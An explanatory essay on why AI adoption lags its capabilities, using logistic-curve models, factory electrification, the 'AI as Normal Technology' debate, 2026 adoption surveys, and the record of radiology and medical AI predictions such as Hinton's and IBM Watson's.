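Besides checking entries, auditors also visit warehouses, question finance directors and argue about the value of doubtful debts. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu think most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to go together, so AI can automate one task without automating the job. If checking takes 40% of an auditor's week and the program does it instantly, the other 60% remains, so each auditor can handle at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many audits. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tasks AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier software has already made most of the available savings.

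Auditors must also learn when to trust the program. Habit can slow adoption of a feature even when nobody has to approve its use. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a better product can quickly remove some barriers to use.

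A firm pays for the trial, the connections and the training before they save any money. Its existing methods still work in the meantime, so it has a reason to wait until something forces a change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. Jobs that a program could already do may therefore last until the next recession.

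### Friction on a curve

The logistic curve gives the share of users, or of work, in year t as

share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling that the share approaches, k sets how fast the share grows, and t0 is the year the share reaches half of L. Licensing lowers L if the law reserves some of the work for people. Retraining and connecting old systems one at a time both lower k. Validation, missing insurance and the wait for investment mainly push back t0.

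If a technology's adoption follows a logistic curve with ceiling L = 0.9, growth rate k = 0.8 and a midpoint in year 5, its share in year 6 is 0.9/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 62%. If friction moves the midpoint to year 9 and changes nothing else, the share in year 6 is 0.9/(1 + e^2.4), or 7.5%. A scenario that assumed the earlier midpoint would overstate the year 6 share by a factor of about eight, although the technology is only four years late and reaches the same 62% in year 10.

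| Effect of friction | L | k | t0 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 15% | 62% | 88% | 90% |
| Later midpoint | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.7% | 7.5% | 62% | 89% |
| Slower growth from the same start | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 5% | 15% | 45% | 79% |
| Lower ceiling | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 | 5% | 21% | 29% | 30% |

With slower growth, the technology falls further behind every year, reaching 15% adoption three years late and 45% five years late. Halving the growth rate k also moves the midpoint from year 5 to year 10, because both curves start from 1.6% in year 0.

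Slow growth and a low ceiling are hard to tell apart from early adoption figures. In year 3 both curves are at about 5%, but by year 15 the slow-growth curve is at 79% and the low-ceiling curve is at 30%. A scenario writer who sees that adoption is behind schedule therefore does not yet know whether to delay the main event or drop it.

### The electrification of factories

The economist Paul David used factory electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990. According to his figures, cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the lightbulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

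A steam-powered factory typically had one central engine that turned steel shafts hung from the ceiling along each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

The first factory owners to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Steam was often still cheaper in plants that used a lot of power, so electric motors spread first in industries such as printing, which needed cleanliness and steady speed. Owners later gave each group of machines its own motor (group drive), and eventually each machine (unit drive).

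The largest gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. With no overhead shafts to support, owners could build light single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials moved, and alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In that decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1%.

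On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, those shares imply a k of about 0.15 for 1900 to 1919 and about 0.13 for the 1920s. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% takes around thirty years, compared with five and a half when k is 0.8. Productivity growth jumped in the 1920s even though electric power spread no faster than before. The share of power that came from electricity was a poor measure of how many owners had reorganised their factories around it.

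Old plants were only part of the cause. David and Wright also point to cheaper electricity, which came after utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, and to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages, relative to prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Someone in 1900 who understood motors perfectly could not have used that knowledge to predict when productivity would surge. The history gives good reason to expect a lag while organisations rebuild around a new technology, but it gives no fixed number of years to add to an AI scenario.

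### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean they expect AI to matter little. They argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that deployment can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to need feedback from real use.

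Narayanan and Kapoor draw part of their evidence from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. In most of them, organisations still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mostly to safety, since it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. They also note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

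Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change does not assume that AI will stop improving. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to it. The dispute can therefore be settled with figures on use, but not with test scores. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. That is reasonable, but it leaves fewer dated claims to check. They accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

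### Replies to the argument

Electric motors had to be bought and installed, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, who often use AI against their employers' policies, therefore determine how fast it is adopted, while the hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor studied are among the most cautious. It cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to research cited in Chicago Booth Review.

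Narayanan and Kapoor answer that instant access removes only one of several delays and probably speeds up diffusion slightly. It feels faster because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. If billions of people now talk to chatbots, as stated in Collier's interview with Kokotajlo, that slowdown did not last. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours is harder to dismiss because it concerns how much people use AI, not how many people use it.

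A second reply is that capable AI can remove frictions itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. It also says the adopters who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation of their own use of AI, so slow adoption in hospitals would not slow their research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, go further and criticize writers on artificial general intelligence for treating it as a solvent for human institutions.

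In the audit firm example, each side seems to be right about different frictions. AI could write the software that connects old ledgers to the new program, prepare the licence application and train the staff, which would raise k. It could not make a company's financial year pass sooner or give an insurer ten years of claims history. We can't tell from the history of motors whether a very persuasive AI could get legislators to change the licensing law, because that depends on future systems.

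Kokotajlo conceded his error about chip factories, but he told Collier that the critics' general charge against people who expect fast AI progress is "a myth". His main evidence, the number of chatbot users, measures only adoption, but he also points out that his 2021 story included no economic growth from AI by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call that story's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions of social effects were mostly not even in the right direction.

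Scenario writers can also overestimate friction. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department does not sign major contracts with the leading AI companies until late 2026. The AI Futures Project notes that the department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them in mid-2025. Those contracts show that the companies' AI was available to the department, but not that the department used it.

Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In their joint statement, the two camps also expected gradual diffusion before strong AGI, but agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within ten years, the result would not be normal at all.

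The statement, published by Asterisk, attributes part of the expected delay to rare errors. A system can do a task well on average and still fail in ways that no competent person would, so an organisation that needs high assurance has to plan for those failures. All five signatories thought AI might still be unsuitable for high-assurance settings in 2029. The *AI 2027* writers thought the flaws would probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

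### AI in the workplace in 2026

In December 2026, 25.0% of American business establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was above 60% in computing and publishing, and growth had slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026. Older figures are not comparable because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

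Employees report more use than businesses do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Part of the gap arises because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also puts adoption at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some of the rest probably comes from people who use a chatbot at work although their firm hasn't adopted AI.

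Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put the shares at 45% and 10% a year earlier. Daily use grew faster in log-odds, rising by 0.54 over the year compared with 0.32 for any use. If that pace held, daily use would reach 53% a little over three years after any use did, though two rounded figures are a weak basis for a projection.

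Profits have changed much less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 37% of respondents' companies could attribute some effect on operating profit to AI, essentially the same share as a year earlier, although eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey had 1,719 responses from 97 nations, and more than a third came from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. This mix of respondents is why the share reporting a profit effect can exceed the share of American businesses that use AI at all.

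| Stage | Measure | A year earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by businesses | US establishments that use AI | not comparable | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| Adoption by workers | US employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | Gallup |
| Intensity of use | US employees who use AI daily | 10% | 16% | Gallup |
| Effect on profit | Respondents worldwide who report any effect | about 37% | 37% | McKinsey |

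None of these surveys measures how much AI has replaced workers. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, which provides short-term forecasts that aren't based on narrative scenarios. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. The pace multiplier, actual growth divided by expected growth, was therefore at most just over a half. By late 2025 the forecasts were about right. In December 2026, actual use was 2.3 percentage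 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. They had expected a gain of less than two points from the second quarter's level of about 21%, and the actual gain was about four, so the multiplier was above 2.

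## Radiology

The businesses in the Census Bureau's survey predicted their own use of AI six months ahead, but in radiology we can test predictions over ten years. In 2016 several people gave dates by which computers would interpret X-rays and other medical images, and the earliest of those dates have passed.

### Hinton's prediction and its revisions

Hinton spoke at a 2016 conference called "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", according to the podcast Data Skeptic. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, so his window ran from 2021 to 2026.

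Gans, an economist who was at the conference, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other prominent AI researchers, and that nobody objected to his prediction. In Mukherjee's *AI versus MD* (2017), Hinton instead says that he made it at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". A video of the conference exists, so he probably made the prediction more than once.

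Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice depends on how hospitals work, which was outside Hinton's expertise. It also covers a much longer period than the prediction. A doctor who began the four years of radiology training in 2016 would have finished in about 2020 and could work into the 2050s. Even if AI took over the task a decade later than Hinton predicted, that doctor could still regret choosing radiology.

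Hinton has since revised the prediction several times. He told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. Two months later, in an interview Digital Watch published as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, with radiologists checking its work. He thought he had been "wrong by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

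Hinton gave other reasons in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). Doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and spent his working life interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

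A factor of three corresponds to a pace multiplier of about 0.33 and would move the five-year date to 2031, although Hinton declined to commit to that year. Nobody can check this new forecast yet, and it applies only to reading images. If the number of radiologists was forecast to fall but has risen, no multiplier between 0 and 1 can describe the error.

### Scenarios from 2016 to 2019

Hinton's remark left out every step between a program outperforming radiologists and radiologists no longer being needed. Other people described those steps, and some of them expected the change to be slow.

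In August 2016, Bradley Erickson, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, said he expected computers to produce reports on mammograms (breast X-rays) and chest X-rays within five years, on most CT scans within ten, and on most kinds of imaging within 15 to 20 (Ridley, 2016, *How soon will deep learning affect radiology?*). He thought radiologists would spend the time they saved on patients and invasive procedures. By May 2017 he had shortened the five-year estimate to three years or less (Ridley, 2017, *How will AI affect radiology over the next 20 years?*).

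Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, debated Erickson more than once. In *Not So Elementary* (2016), a report from the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting, he predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years, and that computers would write preliminary reports but not final ones. He reasoned that each program recognises only one kind of thing, but there are more than 20,000 diseases, so replacing radiologists would take thousands of programs, each with its own database of labelled scans. He had once offered to wash the car of the first developer whose program could find the adrenal glands more consistently than an eight-year-old with 15 minutes' training.

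Siegel also asked whom a patient would sue if a computer made a mistake, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve even dozens of such programs. Erickson answered that the money invested in AI would bring political influence, and that the FDA had already cleared one deep-learning program on its performance alone.

Michael Recht and Nick Bryan, two senior radiologists, thought that within ten years radiologists might not look at any scan until a machine had analysed it. Radiology Business' *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2017) reports their forecast alongside that of Jason Kelly, a radiologist turned hospital executive, who expected that people would eventually check about one CT scan in 20. He thought this would happen late in the careers of radiologists then in practice or after they retired, not within a few years.

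*Are Radiologists Prepared for The Future?* (Logsdon, 2019), by a doctor in training, has the most detailed story. It is set in 2035, "plus or minus 5 years", after a recession has put most radiology start-ups out of business and large technology companies have bought their best programs cheaply. In one vignette, Ms Jones arrives with chest pain. Software estimates that she probably has a clot in her lungs, a clinician orders a scan, and the result reaches the clinician's phone before Ms Jones is back from the scanner. The hospital employs one or two radiologists for images the system cannot recognise.

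Logsdon expected adoption to be "much faster than most believe" and described a financial motive for it. Hospitals would cancel their radiology contracts, and the doctors who ordered scans would collect part of the fee for reading them. Logsdon also describes institutional obstacles, writing that the change would require new liability law and years in which radiologists and AI watch each other work.

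In *The End of Radiologists?*, Postal (2019) imagines a field with two radiologists left, one of whom trained the other. Machines take over gradually, beginning with scans that are unlikely to show anything wrong. Voters dislike the idea of removing doctors entirely and politicians won't risk losing an election over it, so the last two posts survive for a while. Postal gives no dates, so we can't judge whether the story gets the pace of deployment right.

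The radiologist Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, rejects the idea that AI will replace radiologists. He compares the future radiologist to a pilot, who stays in charge while software finds nodules and measures tumours. This was close to the majority view in the profession. Of the 1,041 radiologists and trainees surveyed in *An international survey on AI in radiology*, 78% expected AI to become a second reader, 47% expected it to partially replace radiologists, and 3% expected it to replace them fully.

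### Devices and their use

The number of AI programs for radiology grew quickly. Issue Number One, a site from the City University of New York's journalism school, reported in May 2026 that 25 such products were on the American market in 2016, and that the FDA had approved 253 more in the past year. *Reconfiguring work*, a 2026 journal article, puts the total of cleared or approved tools above a thousand.

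Estimates of adoption depend on what researchers count. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Issue Number One estimates that about 30% of American radiologists used it in their routine work in 2025. The lower figure does not show a decline, because it measures regular use and may cover a different population.

AI adoption is higher among departments than among individual radiologists, since one user is enough for a department to count. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, 75% of British radiology departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier (AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*). Among American departments that specialise in the brain and spine, 81% reported using it, mostly for strokes (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues' *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation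 in Neuroradiology Departments*, 2026). In one Swiss network of 20 imaging centres, 91% of radiologists had used AI tools (Antonopoulos, in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting).

All this use has saved radiologists little work. The British census found no sign that AI is reducing radiologists' workload overall. Report drafting helps most often, but only 11% of departments use it and 24% of those report less work, which is fewer than 3% of all departments. In an earlier European survey, 42 radiologists reported a significant reduction in workload from diagnostic AI and 129 reported none, according to the European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists’ practical experience with AI*.

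Turnaround times at the Swiss centres fell by 16% for knee MRI and by 33% for X-rays of injuries. But only one AI result in five was ready before the radiologist reported on the scan, so the rest came too late to help with the reading. Patients can get results sooner even if the radiologist's work takes just as long.

Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that the programs add to his work because he has to check their output. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, saves 15 to 30 minutes per examination with a program that measures kidney volume, which she used to estimate with an on-screen ruler. She is happy to let the program measure, but she told Lohr she would not give up the interpretation.

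Radiologists who have not used AI seem to overestimate its benefits. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* summarises a 2026 survey of 215 breast radiologists, 47% of whom had adopted AI for detecting cancer. Among non-users, 59.3% expected AI to reduce the number of women called back for more tests, but only 34.7% of users had seen this happen. For biopsies, 36.4% of non-users expected a reduction and 9.1% of users had seen one. The users and non-users were different people, and their practices may differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that experts can misjudge a product in their own field without the influence of a narrative scenario.

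### Training posts, pay and vacancies

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the average radiologist's pay at $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Works in Progress gives $520,000 for 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. The two pay figures probably describe consecutive years, since a 9% rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before.

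In May 2026 American employers had 7,469 active advertisements for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Britain is short of 2,300 radiologists. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active American radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% over nearly the same period, to more than 400, so the clinic is a poor guide to the profession as a whole. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the shortage extends to the technologists who operate the scanners, and that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600 of them.

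These figures do not show that AI created jobs. Growth of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, in a country with an ageing population where more people had gained health insurance. The predictions may have worsened the shortage a little. Langlotz writes that they made medical students hesitate, and two trainees emailed Siegel in 2016 to ask whether they should quit.

### Why doctors still read the scans

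Some of the delay came from the programs' narrow scope. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most programs look for one finding in one type of image. Works in Progress reports that about 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. A radiologist would have to run dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

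Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a program trained on another hospital's scans. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers usually train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist described a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Among 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Each new hospital therefore has to validate the program and perhaps retrain it. The validation is institutional friction, but the drop in accuracy is a fault in the technology. A better program could reduce both.

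The FDA's rules steer developers towards products that keep a doctor involved. The agency treats a program as assistive if a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report, and an assistive program only has to match products already on sale. A program that works alone has to meet a higher standard, and its maker must show that it will reject scans it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the few to have met this standard. It accepts only adults not previously diagnosed with the disease, requires two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and must stop and refer the patient if glare or poor focus spoils them. A developer who retrains an approved model needs a new approval.

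Insurance is another obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The company behind IDx-DR instead promises to reimburse clinics for the program's errors if they follow the FDA label. Medicare and Medicaid, the American government's health insurance programmes, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that used AI alone would lose its fee for patients on those programmes.

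Even without these rules, reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI did all the reading instantly and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64).

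A reader of the Works in Progress article disputes the use of the 36% figure. Conversations with colleagues took up only 17.8% of the time, and much of the remainder was teaching and interventional radiology, which uses images to guide procedures such as inserting a tube into an artery. Many radiologists do neither, and the total also included meals and personal time. The reader concludes that a typical radiologist probably spends most of the working day on images. If the true share were 60%, AI could let a radiologist handle at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as many patients. The objection is sound, so AI could reduce the need for radiologists by more than the usual figure implies.

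Whether faster reading reduces the need for radiologists depends on how many scans doctors order. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT within a year. Waiting times for reports roughly halved at hospitals that switched. Works in Progress reports that American doctors ordered 60% more imaging per insured patient in 2008 than in 2000, and that no radiologists were laid off because of the switch.

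A rough calculation shows that the result could have been different. If scans increase by 60% and readers work 27% faster, reading hours rise by about 26% (1.6/1.27 = 1.26). If readers work 98% faster, hours fall by about a fifth (1.6/1.98 = 0.81). The calculation combines American demand with one Canadian hospital's productivity, but it shows why growing demand doesn't guarantee jobs. If AI doubled reading speed, scans would also have to double to keep reading hours the same.

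Demand for scans has kept growing for reasons unrelated to AI. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and emergency doctors who are short of time or afraid of being sued often find it easier to order one. Hinton's own explanation, that cheaper reading leads to more scans, has probably mattered less so far, because most surveys show that AI has barely reduced the work of reading them.

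Some people foresaw part of this by looking at the job in detail. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. For their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors later studied what radiologists do and concluded that people would keep several roles in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

### Computer-aided mammography

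An earlier generation of software had spread through American hospitals under very different incentives. In the 1990s developers produced programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and in trials radiologists who used them did better than radiologists alone. The FDA approved this software, called computer-aided detection, in 1998. After legislation, Medicare began paying for it in 2001, giving radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

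The evidence from ordinary clinics was much less favourable. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. A review of other trials found that the software led to 10% more callbacks without raising the detection rate. Having a second person read each mammogram found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

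A 2004 trial suggests one reason. Twenty specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without them found 68%. The difference was greatest for cancers the software had missed, possibly because the doctors took the absence of a mark to mean the film was clear. Langlotz suggests another reason, that the software gave so many false alarms that radiologists ignored its warnings.

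Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018, about 17 years after it started. Here the institutions that usually slow adoption sped it up. Clinics earned the $7 whether or not the software found anything, so the payment rewarded use regardless of accuracy. In terms of the logistic curve, it raised the growth rate without changing the product's value. A scenario writer would have been wrong to assume that health care always adopts software slowly, or to take 74% adoption of the mammography software as proof that it worked. Today's breast AI has no comparable payment history, and in the 2026 survey 53.3% of breast radiologists named cost as a barrier, more than named any other.

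Even at 74%, substitution was zero. Medicare was paying a doctor to read each mammogram with the software's help.

### Grading the predictions

The dated forecasts look very different depending on the stage of deployment they concern.

| Prediction | Stage | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | Capability | 2021 to 2026 | True of many single findings in tests, much less so in ordinary hospitals |
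| Hinton: no need to train radiologists | Substitution | From 2016 | Record training posts and a shortage |
| Erickson: computers report on mammograms and chest X-rays | Capability | 2020 or 2021 | Software drafts some reports, and doctors sign them |
| Recht and Bryan: AI analyses every scan first | Intensity of use | 2027 | Far off, with one result in five ready in time at the Swiss centres |
| Siegel: more radiologists, with computers writing only preliminary reports | Substitution | 2036 | On course |
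| Logsdon: one or two radiologists per hospital | Substitution | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due, but staff numbers are rising |

Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists have been too early in every case where the date has passed. Forecasts that radiologists would use AI as an assistant have held up well, although few included a number. Recht and Bryan's did, and it will almost certainly turn out next year to have been too early.

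Siegel came closest on staffing, but one of his reasons was wrong. He doubted that the FDA could approve dozens of programs, and it now approves more than 200 a year. Erickson correctly predicted that regulators would adapt, but he misjudged how soon the reports would follow. Approval was the easier step because most of the programs the FDA approved were designed to assist radiologists.

Radiologists are still debating whether AI should read even the simplest scans alone. At their annual meeting in December 2025, Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford argued that AI could read chest X-rays alone once it stopped inventing findings, performed consistently on every condition and had a clear legal framework (Carey, 2025, *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania replied that pathologists do not recheck an automated white blood cell count. If regulators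 and insurers come to treat chest X-rays the same way, AI could begin replacing radiologists there while the rest of radiology stays as it is.

Gans thinks the survival of radiologists' jobs, which looked unusually exposed to AI, should make people more confident about other jobs. But licensing, payment rules and growing demand protect radiologists, and many workers have none of these protections. Machines already make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Hinton expects machines to take over call-centre work too, since people will not make many more calls just because they are cheaper to answer.

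## Medicine outside radiology

Radiologists interpret images, the kind of data that deep learning handled best in 2016. Most other doctors talk to patients, examine them and write records, and some people expected computers to take over much of this work too. An investor, a computer company and a British government review each described such a future, with dates that have passed or soon will.

### Khosla's 80%

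People often quote the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla as predicting that technology will replace 80% of doctors. Liu (2012), in *Vinod Khosla*, reported on a talk he gave in San Francisco that August, with a headline to that effect. But in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, an essay for Fortune that December, Khosla wrote that "eventually, computers will replace 80% of what doctors do". This claim is about tasks and has no date. If computers did 80% of the work, the remaining 20% would keep every doctor busy only if there were five times as many patients. Khosla did expect fewer doctors, each treating many more people.

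Khosla's dates come from a January 2012 essay, Khosla Ventures' *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* He thought software he called Dr. Algorithm might offer second opinions in three or seven years (2015 to 2019). Software that amplifies a doctor's understanding would follow in five or ten years. Within 10 to 15 years (2022 to 2027), he expected to get an opinion from his phone "far more accurate" than the average physician's. He thought medicine would need the best 10% or 20% of doctors for at least two more decades. His slides *2030*, from about 2013, list eight versions of Dr. Algorithm, from v0 in 2015 to v7 in 2029. He did not specify what each version would do, so nobody can grade them. He added, "I will be wrong on the specifics but directionally right".

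The phone prediction has held up best. Chatbots that will discuss almost any symptom reached the public in late 2022, at least three years after his dates for second opinions but early in the window for the phone. Current models probably already beat the average physician on written descriptions of cases, and patients can use them without anybody's permission. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were using AI, although only 8% said that most of their patients admitted it. In the same survey, 40% would never or rarely want patients to get a second opinion from AI, while 37% would sometimes or definitely want it.

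Khosla foresaw part of the technical route. He suggested that techniques for translating languages could turn a patient's vague description of a rash into medical terms, and today's chatbots use a type of neural network that engineers first built for translation. But he gave much more space to gadgets, including a wristband, a phone case that records heart rhythms and a chip that analyses breath. His firm had invested in several of the companies making them.

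He also expected resistance, mainly from people with something to lose. His January forecast depended on continued investment and on keeping the American Medical Association from "quashing such efforts politically". In December he predicted that established companies would lobby, pay or intimidate doctors and regulators. He did not discuss in either essay who would be liable when Dr. Algorithm made a mistake, a question that even a hospital with no wish to protect its doctors' jobs would have to answer.

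### Watson for Oncology

IBM had a product and a sales force as well as a vision. Its computer Watson beat human champions on the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. In October 2013 IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, told executives that Watson should bring in $10 billion a year within ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014). SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014) gives an interim target of $1 billion by 2018 and reports that Watson had earned less than $100 million in total by October 2013.

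Watson for Oncology, the medical product furthest along in clinical use, suggested treatments for cancer patients. In June 2017 IBM's *ASCO 2017 : Des cliniciens présentent de nouvelles preuves* (2017) announced that 48 organisations were using or installing Watson's cancer products, and that Watson's recommendations had matched those of hospital tumour boards, the panels of specialists who discuss each patient, in up to 96% of cases. The English text promised that the product would cover "80 percent of cancer types" by the end of the year, while the French text promised 80% of cancer cases, a much easier target because a few types account for most cases. IBM's executives later described the plan as covering 12 cancers that made up 80% of the world's cases.

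The 96% agreement between Watson and doctors was for lung cancer at one hospital in Bangalore. Agreement was 81% for colon cancer at the same hospital, 83% across several cancers in Bangkok and 73% for high-risk colon cancer in Incheon, South Korea. A Danish hospital found about 33% and decided not to buy the system. Even a high figure would be weak evidence of value, because Watson gave doctors little new information when it agreed with them. When they disagreed, only the patients' later health could have shown who was right, and IBM had published no study of that.

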